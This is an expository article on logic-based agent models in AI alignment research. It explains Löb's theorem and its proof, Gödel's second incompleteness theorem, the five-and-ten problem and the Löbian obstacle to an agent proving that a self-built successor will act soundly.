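# Logic-based models of agents in AI alignment research: the Löbian obstacle and the claim that it applies to every reasoner

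## What is a logic-based agent, and what does the model assume?

A logic-based agent is a theoretical model of an AI program that takes an action only after proving, in a formal system of mathematical logic, that the action meets its goal. The model comes from AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend. Researchers wanted to know how an AI that rewrites its own code, or builds other AIs, could make sure that its goals survive the change. Logic-based agents let them state this question precisely. A theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 implies, roughly, that a formal system cannot prove in general that its own proofs are reliable, so an agent that acts only on proofs cannot approve a successor that reasons the same way. Researchers call this the Löbian obstacle, and some hold that it applies, at least approximately,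 to any intelligence that can reason.

### Where the model came from

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, began this line of research at a series of small workshops. MIRI (2013) lists four participants for the first, which ran from 11 to 18 November 2012: Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI, Paul Christiano of UC Berkeley, and Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász of Google. MIRI reported that, with a logic that assigns probabilities to sentences, the four could define truth in a way that avoids many of the classical paradoxes of self-reference. It added that a similar approach might work around Löb's theorem, but nobody had explored this yet. Eight more people joined the four for the first part of a second workshop in April 2013.

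In June 2013, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* (Yudkowsky, 2013) announced a draft paper on research by Yudkowsky and Herreshoff that both earlier workshops had refined. An agent design "tiles" if it approves the construction of very similar agents, with similar goals, so that the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor. MIRI (2013) announced the Löbian obstacle as the focus of its third workshop, in July. MIRI (2013) put it on the programme again for December, together with probabilistic logic. The December workshop produced seven short technical reports, and MIRI noted that several of them built on work from July and November.

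Yudkowsky considered proof because an agent might rewrite itself many times. If each rewrite has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of corrupting the agent's goals, the goals have about a 37 per cent chance of surviving a thousand rewrites. Testing each new version on sample problems may lower the risk per step, but the remaining risk compounds. A proof from true axioms adds no such risk, however many steps follow. Yudkowsky said he had no hope of absolute safety, and he had in mind only certain early rewrites that take place inside a computer chip, where almost everything happens predictably.

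### Formal systems and Peano arithmetic

A formal system, or theory, consists of a language, a list of axioms and some rules of inference. Mathematicians have tried to write down such lists since Euclid, usually for one domain at a time, such as geometry or number theory, as *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorem* (2021) explains. The modern notion also requires a mechanical method for deciding whether a given sentence is an axiom and whether a given step follows a rule, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems*. A proof is then a finite list of sentences in which each is an axiom or follows from earlier ones. A computer can check a proof, even one that may have taken a century to find.

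The system that matters most here is Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard formal system for the natural numbers. Its language has a symbol 0, a mark ′ for "the next number", and signs for addition and multiplication, so that 0′ is one and 0″ is two. Two of its axioms govern addition: x + 0 = x, and x + y′ = (x + y)′. From these, a proof that one and one make two takes three lines:

1. 0′ + 0′ = (0′ + 0)′, by the second axiom with 0′ for x and 0 for y.
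2. 0′ + 0 = 0′, by the first axiom.
3. 0′ + 0′ = 0″, by putting line 2 into line 1.

PA also has the scheme of induction. If a property holds of 0, and holds of x′ whenever it holds of x, then it holds of every number. The scheme is an infinite set of axioms, one for each formula of the language, but a program can check whether a given formula is one of them. Without induction, the remaining axioms prove 0 + 0 = 0, 0 + 0′ = 0′, and so on for each particular number, but not the general statement that 0 + x = x for all x. Induction makes that statement easy to prove. The Löbian obstacle arises from a similar gap between proving each case and proving all of them at once.

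A formal system is consistent if it never proves both a sentence and its negation. A system that proves both A and ¬A (the negation of A) proves every sentence X, because it can infer "A or X" from A, and then infer X from "A or X" and ¬A. A program that acts on proofs in such a system would find a proof in favour of any action.

A system is sound if everything it proves is true. Soundness is stronger than consistency. A sound system must be consistent, since a sentence and its negation cannot both be true, but a consistent system can be unsound. For example, axioms about a lamp can be free of contradiction and still be wrong about the lamp. Mathematicians generally take PA to be sound because its axioms seem plainly true of the natural numbers. Löb's theorem is relevant to whether PA can prove its own soundness.

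### How arithmetic can state that a sentence is provable

PA's language describes only numbers, so it has no words for sentences, proofs or programs. In his work on incompleteness, Kurt Gödel got around this by using numbers to stand for pieces of text. Earlham College's *Gödel's Proof* describes the essence of the method as assigning numbers to the symbols of the language, which lets a system express facts about what is provable in it.

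A toy version shows that nothing mysterious happens. Let the digit 1 stand for the symbol 0, 2 for ′, 3 for +, 4 for =, 5 and 6 for the two brackets, and 7 for the arrow → ("if … then"). The sentence 0 + 0 = 0 becomes the number 13141. A proof is a list of sentences, so its code can be the codes of those sentences in a row with the digit 9 between them. (The full language has more symbols than this, so a real coding needs longer blocks of digits.)

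Facts about text now become facts about numbers. If two texts have codes x and y, the code of the first followed by the second is x × 10ᵏ + y, where k is the number of digits in y. The most common rule of inference allows a step from φ and (φ → ψ) to ψ. To check such a step, a computer searches the earlier lines for the code of φ and for the number formed by writing 5, the code of φ, 7, the code of ψ and 6 in a row. All of this is arithmetic that PA can express, so the language of PA has a formula Proof(n, m) that is true exactly when n is the code of a proof of the sentence with code m. "φ is provable" becomes "there is a number n such that Proof(n, the code of φ)", which logicians abbreviate as □φ. When discussing several systems, they add a subscript to show which one they mean, as in □_PA φ.

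□φ is easily confused with φ, and the whole subject depends on keeping them apart. Even if φ is a sentence about a lamp, □φ is a sentence about numbers, which is true if some number encodes a proof of φ and false otherwise. A program that checks 0, 1, 2 and so on will eventually find such a number if φ has a proof, but will run forever if it doesn't. No program can correctly answer yes or no for every sentence, so in the terms of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a mechanical method can list the set of provable sentences but not decide it.

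The same coding works for computer programs and the records of their runs, so PA can state, and often prove, that the program with code p prints 2 and stops.

### The agent and a world with two switches

A logic-based agent has a formal system, a goal and a list of possible actions. The goal is a sentence G that is true or false depending on how things turn out. For each action b, the system's language also contains a sentence stating that the agent takes b, and we write this sentence as b too. The agent searches through the proofs of its system. If it finds a proof of b → G for some b on the list, it takes that action. Otherwise it does nothing.

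Researchers outside MIRI have described the model in much the same way. Weaver (2013), in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness*, enumerates the actions open to a machine and lets it take one only if it can prove that the action will achieve G. Hibbard (2014), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, stresses that a logic-based agent has no numbers to maximise, unlike the agents that most AI theory studies, which give every outcome a numerical utility and aim for the highest expected value.

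For a small case, take a world with two switches and a lamp that needs both. The agent can flip switch 1 (f₁) or switch 2 (f₂). S₁ and S₂ stand for "switch 1 is on now" and "switch 2 is on now", N₁ and N₂ for the same a moment later, and L for "the lamp is on a moment later". The goal G is L. The axioms are:

1. S₁. (Switch 1 is on.)
2. ¬S₂. (Switch 2 is off.)
3. (f₂ and ¬S₂) → N₂. (Flipping switch 2 when it is off turns it on.)
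4. (f₂ and S₁) → N₁. (Flipping switch 2 leaves switch 1 on.)
5. (f₁ and S₁) → ¬N₁. (Flipping switch 1 when it is on turns it off.)
6. L if and only if N₁ and N₂.

A short proof justifies flipping switch 2. If f₂ holds, axioms 2 and 3 give N₂, and axioms 1 and 4 give N₁. Axiom 6 then gives L. This proves f₂ → L, which is the same as f₂ → G, so the agent flips switch 2.

No such proof exists for switch 1. If the agent flips only switch 1, both switches end up off and the lamp stays dark. All six axioms hold in that situation but f₁ → L is false, so correct rules of inference cannot lead from the axioms to f₁ → L.

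Axiom 4 is needed because the other axioms leave open the possibility that flipping switch 2 turns switch 1 off. Without it, the proof fails and the agent does nothing, even though it could have turned on the lamp. A logic-based agent is passive when it lacks the knowledge to complete a proof, but false knowledge is worse. If the bulb has burnt out, axiom 6 is wrong, and the agent flips the switch because of a valid proof that the lamp will turn on, but the lamp stays off.

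If the system is sound, however, the agent never takes an action that fails. Suppose it takes b, so that the sentence b is true. The agent has proved b → G, and a sound system proves only true sentences, so b → G is also true. G follows from these two sentences. This argument is the reason for the construction, and it uses soundness only once, to conclude that b → G is true.

### What the idealisations are for

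The first papers assume many things that aren't true of any real machine. Yudkowsky himself called the content of the draft "very far off from how a realistic AI would work".

The basic model has a deterministic, fully known environment. The axioms fix what follows from each action, so the agent looks for a proof of b → G and doesn't have to estimate anything. Yudkowsky said he used first-order logic, the standard logic of "and", "not", "for all" and "there is", for convenience, because it has well-developed tools for reasoning about provability. He conceded that it fits most real environments badly, apart from computer chips, which use energy to keep every bit clearly 0 or 1. Logic is also monotonic, meaning that a proof remains valid whatever the agent learns later. A probability can fall with new evidence, which makes it much harder to describe how one agent relies on another's conclusions.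 The draft extends the model to deterministic environments that the agent only partly knows, and includes an extension to probabilities described in the abstract as "very crude". It leaves open how a self-modifying agent that reasons with probabilities should make decisions.

Hibbard objects to the assumption, arguing that an agent's knowledge of its environment depends on its observations and on the prior probabilities it assigned to various environments, which are arbitrary. A proof about the environment depends on the same priors, so it is no more reliable than a statistical calculation. This seems right for goals in the outside world, as in the example of the burnt-out bulb. The objection is weaker for the narrower task Yudkowsky had in mind, checking a change to code that runs on a chip, because the designers' specification supplies axioms that are very nearly true.

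The model also assumes that the agent can search for proofs without limit. Yudkowsky defended this assumption with a comparison to chess. He argued that someone who cannot say how a machine with infinite computing power would play perfect chess has not understood the game, and has no hope of building a player with limited power. Being able to say it is still a long way from building Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world champion in 1997. The assumption also rules out lack of time as the explanation when an agent fails to approve a successor.

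The comparison helps only if the model captures the right problem, and a commenter on the announcement doubted that it does. The commenter asked why we should learn more about a future AI from proof-searching agents than from other things that improve themselves, such as an economy or a chess program that adjusts its own weights after each match. Yudkowsky answered that a first formalisation is useful because it lets us say that it cannot do X because of Y, which we could not say before. He admitted that he was not certain the chess analogy holds. His answer is a decent defence of starting with some formal model, but it gives no reason to expect results about these agents to apply to other designs, which needs a separate argument.

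The goal, thirdly, is all or nothing. Any action with a proof behind it is as good as any other, and an agent that could turn on the lamp by flipping a switch or by rewiring the house would take whichever proof it found first. This is crude, but it keeps a separate difficulty out of the way. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, describe a proof-searching agent that may take a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill and is supposed to get as much money as it can. It looks for a proof that assigns a payoff to each choice, takes the five if the proven payoff for the five is higher, and otherwise takes the ten. Given enough time to search, it takes the five. It finds a proof that taking the ten would yield nothing. And the sentence it has proved is true, because in logic "if P then Q" counts as true whenever P is false, and this agent does not take the ten. (That the proof exists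 follows from Löb's theorem.)

An agent with a yes-or-no goal can also prove empty conditionals, but they cannot make it fail, because if it takes b, then b is true and b → G is no longer empty. Later work has nevertheless moved on from this kind of goal. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) keeps the question of which agents tile and sketches answers for agents that maximise expected utility.

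### An agent inside its own world

The remaining assumption makes the model more realistic than most of its predecessors. The agent is an object in the world it reasons about.

The best-known contrast is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical definition of an ideal learning agent. At each step AIXI sends out an action a and receives an observation o and a reward r. At step k, with m as the last step, it picks its action by this rule, which Demski and Garrabrant reproduce:

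$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{o_k r_k} \dots \max_{a_m} \sum_{o_m r_m} [r_k + \dots + r_m] \sum_{q:\, U(q, a_1 \dots a_m) = o_1 r_1 \dots o_m r_m} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The formula is easiest to read from the right. Each q is a program that might be the environment, and U is a machine that runs it. The last sum includes every program that would respond to the actions a₁ to aₘ with exactly these observations and rewards. It weights each program by 2^(−ℓ(q)), where ℓ(q) is the program's length, so a program one bit longer counts half as much. These weights multiply the total reward from now to the end. The alternating sums and maxima cover the steps up to m, with each sum taken over what the environment might send back and each maximum over what AIXI could do next.

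AIXI does reasonably well in every computable environment, under some assumptions. But AIXI itself is not computable, so no program q on its list can contain it, and it has no hypothesis in which it is part of the world. One consequence, called the anvil problem, is that AIXI cannot represent that an anvil dropped on its hardware would destroy it. Yudkowsky still considered AIXI real progress because it let people state such flaws precisely.

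Demski and Garrabrant illustrate the two situations with two agents, Alexei and Emmy. Alexei plays a video game. He sees the screen, presses the buttons, can hold the whole game in his head, and never has to think about himself. Emmy lives inside the environment she is trying to change. She is smaller than it and made of the same parts, and her own choice is one of the facts about it.

The logic-based agent is in Emmy's position. However long its search runs, it is an ordinary program, so it has a code number, and its system can contain axioms and theorems about it. In the switch world, the sentence f₂ just stood for an event. In the full model, it is an arithmetical statement that the program with a certain code number outputs "flip switch 2". Other programs have code numbers too, and building one is an action like flipping a switch, which the agent may take once it has proved that doing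 so leads to G. The obvious proof would copy the argument from soundness. The new program acts only on proofs, and whatever it proves is true, so whatever it does achieves G. Someone outside the system can assume that whatever the new program proves is true, but the agent has to prove this within its own system, as □φ → φ for every sentence φ on which the new program might act.

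## What does Löb's theorem say, and why is it true?

The statements □φ → φ, one for each sentence φ, together form the soundness schema. Löb's theorem settles which of them a system can prove about its own proofs. It applies to every formal system T that includes PA, and to every sentence φ in T's language:

If T proves □φ → φ, then T proves φ.

Logicians write "T proves φ" as T ⊢ φ, so in symbols the theorem is that if T ⊢ □φ → φ, then T ⊢ φ. The signs ⊢ and □ are easy to mix up because both concern provability. T ⊢ φ is a statement we make about T from outside, while □φ is a sentence of arithmetic, which T itself may or may not prove.

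The converse is trivial, because if T proves φ, it also proves "if X, then φ" for any X, including □φ. Together with Löb's theorem, this means that T proves □φ → φ for exactly the sentences φ that it proves.

For example, nobody has proved Goldbach's conjecture, which says that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. A mathematician might try to prove, using only PA, the seemingly much more modest claim that if PA proves the conjecture, then the conjecture is true. Oddly, Löb's theorem implies that this is no easier than proving the conjecture itself in PA, because the theorem's proof shows how to turn a PA proof of the modest claim into a PA proof of the conjecture.

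If PA's axioms are true, so is everything that follows from them, and therefore every statement in the soundness schema is true. An essay in Inference calls Löb's result surprising for this reason. For example, PA cannot prove the statement □(0 = 0′) → 0 = 0′, where 0 = 0′ means that zero equals one. The statement is nevertheless true, because PA does not prove that zero equals one.

Löb was answering a question that the logician Leon Henkin had asked in 1952. Gödel had constructed a sentence equivalent to the statement that it is *not* provable, and had shown that a consistent system cannot prove it. Henkin asked about a sentence H equivalent to the statement that it *is* provable, so that PA ⊢ H ↔ □H. H is true if PA proves it and false if PA doesn't, and at first sight neither case leads to a contradiction. *Solution of a Problem of Leon Henkin* (Löb, 1955) showed that PA proves H. The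 equivalence gives PA ⊢ □H → H, and from this Löb's theorem gives PA ⊢ H. An earlier version of the paper covered only Henkin's sentence, and the journal's referee suggested the general form.

### The derivability conditions

The proof needs three facts about □, called the derivability conditions. They hold for any sentences A and B:

1. If T ⊢ A, then T ⊢ □A. Whatever the system proves, it also proves to be provable.
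2. T ⊢ □(A → B) → (□A → □B). The system proves that if "if A, then B" and A are both provable, so is B.
3. T ⊢ □A → □□A. The system proves that if A is provable, then it is provable that A is provable.

Condition 1 holds because checking a proof is a finite calculation. If T proves A, some number n encodes the proof, and PA can carry out the calculation that confirms this. The condition covers only sentences that T proves, so it does not give A → □A ("if A is true, then A is provable"), which fails for any truth that T cannot prove.

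A proof of A → B and a proof of A can be combined into a proof of B by writing one after the other and adding B as the last line. In the toy code, this means joining the two proofs' numbers with a 9 between them, then adding another 9 and the code of B. PA can prove that this always produces the code of a proof of B, so condition 2 holds.

Condition 3 requires PA itself to prove condition 1. For condition 1, PA only has to check by calculation that a particular number n encodes a proof of A. For condition 3, it has to prove that this calculation would succeed for any n that encodes a proof of A, and the proof of this general claim uses induction. *The Unprovability of Consistency*, a chapter of a logic textbook, estimates that the full argument would take about a dozen pages of "tedious tinkering" and omits it.

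Löb's own list had five conditions. He took four from a 1939 textbook by David Hilbert and Paul Bernays and added the one that is now condition 3. Later logicians found that three of the five were enough.

The proof uses nothing else about □, so the theorem holds for every formula that meets the conditions, as LessWrong's *Löb's Theorem* points out. Some of these formulas have little to do with provability. For example, "x is the code of a sentence" meets all three conditions because PA can prove it of every sentence. A formula for truth would meet them too. Suppose T had a formula True for which it proved True(A) ↔ A, for every sentence A. Then T would prove True(A) → A for every A, and by Löb's theorem it would prove every A. So no consistent system of this kind can define truth for its own language, a result named after the logician Alfred Tarski. Soundness therefore has to be stated as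 a schema, with a separate statement for each φ, because the single sentence "everything provable is true" would need a truth formula, which Tarski's theorem rules out.

### How a sentence of arithmetic can refer to itself

The proof also needs a sentence about its own provability, which the diagonal lemma supplies. For any formula C(x) with one variable x, there is a sentence D such that T proves D ↔ C(the code of D). In effect, D states that it has the property C.

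The trick also works in English, in a form due to the philosopher W. V. Quine. Take the phrase *is provable when its own quotation comes before it*, and put its quotation in front of it:

"is provable when its own quotation comes before it" is provable when its own quotation comes before it.

The sentence refers to itself without using the words "this sentence". It describes the text formed by putting a certain phrase's quotation in front of that phrase, and that text is the sentence itself.

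In arithmetic, code numbers play the part of quotations. The construction in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Diagonalization Lemma* relies on a mechanical operation that we can call sub. Given the code a of a formula and a number n, sub(a, n) is the code of the sentence that results from writing n in place of x in that formula. PA can express this operation because it is a calculation on numbers. The sentence D then takes four steps:

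1. Let B(x) be the formula "the number sub(x, x) has property C".
2. B(x) is a piece of text, so it has a code. Call it k.
3. Let D be B(k), which is the sentence "the number sub(k, k) has property C".
4. Calculate sub(k, k). It is the code of the sentence that results from writing k in place of x in the formula with code k. That formula is B(x), so the resulting sentence is B(k), which is D.

T can do the calculation in step 4, so it proves that D holds if and only if the code of D has property C. D contains only k, the code of the shorter recipe B(x). It doesn't have to contain its own code, which would make it longer than itself.

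To prove Löb's theorem, let C(x) be "if the sentence with code x is provable, then φ". The lemma gives a sentence ψ for which T proves ψ ↔ (□ψ → φ).

### The proof

The argument follows an old paradox, which Löb also described in his paper. Take the sentence "If this sentence is true, then Santa Claus exists", and call it S. Suppose S is true. Then, as S states, if S is true, Santa Claus exists. Since we are supposing that S is true, Santa Claus exists. We have now shown that if S is true, Santa Claus exists. But this is what S states, so S is true, and therefore Santa Claus exists. The same reasoning "proves" any claim, and, as Löb noted, it doesn't use the word "not".

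Löb's proof replaces "true" with "provable". This blocks the paradox, because we can't in general pass from "φ is provable" to φ. The assumption of the theorem, T ⊢ □φ → φ, restores that one step for one sentence φ. In the version from *The Unprovability of Consistency*, T proves each of the following lines:

1. ψ ↔ (□ψ → φ), by the diagonal lemma.
2. ψ → (□ψ → φ), which is half of line 1.
3. □(ψ → (□ψ → φ)), from line 2 by condition 1.
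4. □ψ → □(□ψ → φ), from line 3 by condition 2.
5. □ψ → (□□ψ → □φ), from line 4 by condition 2 again.
6. □ψ → □□ψ, by condition 3.
7. □ψ → □φ, from lines 5 and 6.
8. □φ → φ, by the assumption of the theorem.
9. □ψ → φ, from lines 7 and 8.
10. ψ, from lines 1 and 9, because line 9 is the right-hand side of line 1.
11. □ψ, from line 10 by condition 1.
12. φ, from lines 9 and 11.

Lines 1 to 7 hold for every φ, true or false. They show only that a proof of ψ would yield a proof of φ. Line 8 introduces the assumption, and the remaining lines complete the Santa Claus argument.

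PA can carry out this argument about itself. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic*, Löb also showed that PA proves □(□φ → φ) → □φ, which is his theorem written as a sentence of arithmetic. A logic-based agent that uses PA can therefore apply the theorem when it reasons about its own proofs.

The theorem also gives a method of proof. To prove φ in PA, we can assume that φ is provable and try to derive φ from that. If we succeed, we have proved □φ → φ, and φ follows by the theorem. Assuming that φ is provable is usually very little help in deriving φ, so the method is not cheating, though it feels that way, much as mathematical induction does at first.

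### Gödel's second incompleteness theorem

Let ⊥ stand for a contradiction, such as ¬(0 = 0). A system can then express its own consistency as ¬□⊥. "Not X" means the same as "if X, then a contradiction", so ¬□⊥ is equivalent to □⊥ → ⊥, which is the soundness schema with ⊥ in place of φ.

Suppose T proves its own consistency. Then T proves □⊥ → ⊥, and by Löb's theorem T proves ⊥, so T is inconsistent. A consistent system that includes PA therefore cannot prove its own consistency, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

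Löb's theorem can also be derived from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, and many people find this proof easier to follow. The derivation isn't circular, because Gödel's theorem, announced in 1931, long before Löb's paper, has its own proof from the same three conditions. Suppose T proves □φ → φ, and add ¬φ to T as a new axiom. The enlarged system proves ¬□φ, meaning that T has no proof of φ. T has a proof of φ exactly when adding ¬φ to T leads to a contradiction, so the enlarged system has proved its own consistency. By Gödel's theorem, the enlarged system must be inconsistent, and therefore T proves φ.

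Even if a system could prove its own consistency, the proof would give little reason to believe that the system is consistent. *The Unprovability of Consistency* notes that an inconsistent system can prove every statement, including its own consistency.

### Two misreadings

If PA is sound, every statement of the form □φ → φ is true, even though PA does not prove most of them. So Löb's theorem does not show that PA is unsound, or even suspect, as it is sometimes misread to do.

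The title of the forum post *Löb's theorem simply shows that Peano arithmetic cannot prove its own soundness* gets this right, but the post at first described □φ → φ as a statement of consistency. When a commenter pointed out that soundness is the stronger property, the author tried to prove the two equivalent. The argument was that if the system is unsound, some φ is provable but false, so ¬φ is true, hence provable, and the system proves a contradiction. The mistake is "hence provable", which applies condition 1 to a sentence that is merely true. No such proof can work, because a system can be consistent but unsound. One example is PA with the added false axiom "PA is inconsistent". If this axiom led to a contradiction, PA could refute it and so prove its own consistency, which Gödel's theorem rules out. The enlarged system is therefore consistent, although one of its axioms is false.

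Another commenter objected that the title understates the theorem. A single unprovable case of □φ → φ would be enough to show that PA can't prove the whole schema. Löb's theorem goes further and shows that PA can prove □φ → φ only when it can prove φ. The objection seems fair, and it matters for agents because a system with only a few gaps in its self-trust might still be usable, whereas PA has a gap at every sentence it can't prove.

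A stronger system can prove PA sound, contrary to the other misreading of the theorem, which is that nobody can. The box in the theorem refers to the system doing the proving. Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory with the axiom of choice (ZFC), a much stronger system in which mathematicians can formalise nearly all of their work, can prove that PA's axioms are true of the natural numbers and that the rules of inference preserve truth. ZFC therefore proves □_PA φ → φ for every sentence φ of arithmetic. The theorem only prevents ZFC from proving □_ZFC φ → φ in general. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the same point about Gödel's results, which concern what a particular system can derive and leave open whether some other argument might be conclusive.

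A stronger system has the same problem. Someone who is convinced that ZFC is sound can add "ZFC is consistent" as an axiom, then add the consistency of the enlarged system, and so on. Each system in this sequence can prove the earlier ones consistent, but none can prove its own consistency, and neither can a system that combines infinitely many of them. A proof in a stronger system would also not reassure a sceptic, because anyone who doubts ZFC has at least as much reason to doubt a system that contains it.

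### The five-and-ten problem

Demski and Garrabrant's money-seeking agent takes five dollars instead of ten because it finds a proof that taking the ten would yield nothing. Löb's theorem explains why such a proof exists. The steps are easier to follow in Alex Flint's version, which uses a self-driving car.

The car can take a fast route and arrive at 1 pm, or a slow route and arrive at 2 pm. It has an accurate map and an accurate description of its own program. The program considers three possible arrival times (1, 2 and 3 pm) for each route, which makes nine sentences of the form "if the car takes FAST, it arrives at x, and if it takes SLOW, it arrives at y". It shuffles the nine sentences and searches for a proof of each in turn, up to a million characters long. As soon as it finds a proof, the car takes the route with the earlier arrival time in that sentence.

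Suppose the shuffle happens to put this sentence first, and call it φ:

(FAST → 3 pm) and (SLOW → 2 pm).

It looks false, since the fast route takes the car to its destination by 1 pm. But the car can reason as follows:

1. Suppose φ is provable.
2. Then the program finds the proof in its first search. Since φ gives 3 pm for FAST and 2 pm for SLOW, the car takes SLOW.
3. According to the map, a car that takes SLOW arrives at 2 pm. So SLOW → 2 pm is true.
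4. The car takes only one route, so it doesn't take FAST. That makes FAST → 3 pm true, for the same reason as the claim about the ten dollars.
5. Steps 3 and 4 together give φ. Without the supposition, this proves □φ → φ.
6. By Löb's theorem, the car's system proves φ.
7. The program finds the proof of φ, and the car takes SLOW.

The car hasn't proved anything false. φ is true because the car doesn't take the fast route. The car can also prove FAST → 1 pm from its map, and this doesn't contradict FAST → 3 pm, since both are true of a car that doesn't take the fast route. The result depends on the order of the search. If the shuffle had put the sentence with the correct times first, the car would have proved it from the map and taken the fast route.

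Löb's theorem concerns proofs of any length, so a car that stops searching for proofs at a million characters needs a version for proofs of limited length. The mathematician Andrew Critch has worked out such a version.

A reader called JBlack found a mistake in Flint's first description of the program. In that version, the program searched, for each sentence, for a proof that it was *consistent* with the car's model of the world. Such a proof would also show that the model itself is consistent, since nothing is consistent with a contradictory model. By Gödel's second theorem, a car with a consistent model could never find one, so it would work through all nine sentences without choosing a route. Flint changed the program to search for a proof of the sentence itself, with the model as the starting assumptions. The argument above uses this corrected version.

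Readers also questioned whether the example matters. One attributed the problem to confusing the "if … then" of logic with that of ordinary English, and asked why this was more interesting than any other programming error. The diagnosis is right, but the error is easy to make, because it seems sensible to look for a proof of what each action would lead to and then take the action with the best result. This method goes wrong when the program can also prove things about its own choice, because a logical conditional about an action it won't take is true whatever result it names.

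*Question/Issue with the 5/10 Problem* raises a different doubt, about a version in which the agent halts only when it proves the sentence that favours the five dollars. The post argues that such an agent is not trying to get as much money as it can, so its failure is uninteresting. This objection does not apply to Flint's car, because its program treats all nine sentences alike and would follow a proof in favour of either route.

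Researchers call statements like FAST → 3 pm spurious counterfactuals. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* mentions one attempted fix for agents that search for proofs, the "chicken rule". The program first looks for a proof that it will not take a given action, and if it finds one, it immediately takes that action. A sound system never finds such a proof, because the action would make the proved sentence false. The rule breaks the car's argument at step 2, because even if φ is provable, the car might already have found a proof that it doesn't take FAST, and have taken FAST for that reason. With no limit on the length of proofs, the car cannot rule this out, because it would have to prove that its system never proves a certain sentence, which would amount to proving the system consistent.

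## How does the theorem keep an agent from trusting its successor?

A logic-based agent treats building another agent like any other action, so it needs a proof that doing so leads to its goal. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) analysed the case of an agent A₁ that considers building an agent A₀ in section 2 of *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*. A₀ has the same goal G and, like A₁, takes an action b only after finding a proof of b → G in its own formal system.

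### What the builder would have to prove

A₁ doesn't have to show that A₀ will accomplish anything. A₀ may find no proof and do nothing, and the paper's later criteria accept "nothing happens" as an outcome alongside G. What A₁ has to show is that no action A₀ takes will fail. Let □₀ stand for provability in A₀'s system, and let b also stand for the sentence "A₀ takes b". The natural argument has three lines, each of which has to hold for every action b open to A₀:

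1. b → □₀(b → G). If A₀ takes b, then A₀'s system proves that b leads to G.
2. □₀(b → G) → (b → G). If A₀'s system proves that b leads to G, then b does lead to G.
3. b → G. If A₀ takes b, the goal is met.

Line 3 follows from lines 1 and 2 by the same reasoning that shows that an agent whose system is sound never takes an action that fails.

A₁ can prove line 1 by reading A₀'s program. If the only command that moves A₀'s motors comes after a check for a valid proof, then A₀ never moves without one, and A₁ can establish this without knowing what A₀ will prove. Line 2 is another matter, because no amount of reading A₀'s program will show that the proofs it finds have true conclusions. *The Loebian obstacle and why you should care*, a forum post that paraphrases this part of the paper, writes the requirement as

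$$A_1 \Vdash \forall b_i: \left(\Box_0 \ulcorner \bar{b}_i \to G \urcorner \to (\bar{b}_i \to G)\right)$$

The sign ⊩ means that the agent has reached the conclusion on its right, b̄ᵢ is the sentence that A₀ takes action bᵢ, and the corner brackets mark the code number of the sentence inside them. The rest is line 2. With φ for b → G, it becomes □₀φ → φ, so A₁ needs one instance of the soundness schema for each action on A₀'s list. (If the list is infinite, A₁ needs a version of the schema that covers all the cases in a single sentence. Löb's theorem extends to that version.)

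Suppose both agents use the same system T. By Löb's theorem, T proves line 2 for an action b only if T proves b → G. So A₁ could prove line 2 for every b only if it could already prove that each action on A₀'s list leads to the goal. It would have to approve all of A₀'s possible actions in advance, including those A₀ is meant to reject.

The lamp with two switches shows where the argument fails. Suppose A₁ wants to leave A₀ in charge of the switches. The axioms prove f₂ → L (flipping switch 2 turns on the lamp), so they also prove line 2 for f₂. They don't prove f₁ → L, so by Löb's theorem they don't prove □(f₁ → L) → (f₁ → L). The latter is true, because a sound system proves f₁ → L only if A₀ leaves switch 1 alone. But A₁ cannot derive it from what it knows about the lamp, and line 3 requires line 2 for every action.

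The problem also arises when the goal is not all or nothing. *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) derives it for an agent that judges actions by expected utility and is uncertain about what it will observe next. The agent has a fallback policy, such as doing nothing, and a component called the suggester, which the designers don't fully trust. The suggester may propose an action together with a proof that its expected utility is at least as high as that of the fallback. The agent takes the action if the proof is valid and otherwise follows the fallback.

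Suppose the suggester proposes a rewrite that keeps this architecture but installs a new suggester and a new fallback. Fallenstein and Soares assume that the agent can prove the new fallback at least as good as the old one. The agent still has to prove that the new version will choose an action at least as good as the new fallback, whatever it observes. The agent can see from the program that the new version either uses its fallback, which leaves nothing to prove, or has a valid proof that its chosen action is at least as good. In the second case, the agent again has to infer that what the new version has proved is true.

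If both versions use the same system, Löb's theorem implies that the agent can make this inference in general only if it can already prove, for every observation and every possible action, that the action is at least as good as the fallback. This is absurd, because it would make the fallback the worst of all possible policies. If the fallback is to do nothing, the agent would have to prove that no possible action is worse than doing nothing.

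### Why the builder cannot check each action

In the world with two switches, A₁ can avoid this obstacle by running A₀'s search itself and finding that A₀ flips switch 2. A₀ then doesn't flip switch 1, so f₁ is false and f₁ → L is vacuously true, as in the five-and-ten problem. With both actions accounted for, A₁ can approve A₀.

This works because A₀ has nothing to find that A₁ can't find just as easily. An agent normally builds a successor to find things it hasn't found itself, perhaps with a faster computer or a better search method. If A₁ could work out all of A₀'s actions beforehand, it could take them itself and wouldn't need A₀. A₀ will also have to respond to future observations, and A₁ would have to work out A₀'s response to every possible one. The difficulty grows with each generation. If A₀ improves itself and builds something cleverer still, A₁ would have to predict the actions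 of a program whose design it may not be able to understand.

Similarly, the designers of a strong chess program expect it to beat them, but they can't predict its moves, since otherwise they could play just as well. Their confidence comes from what they know about how it chooses moves.

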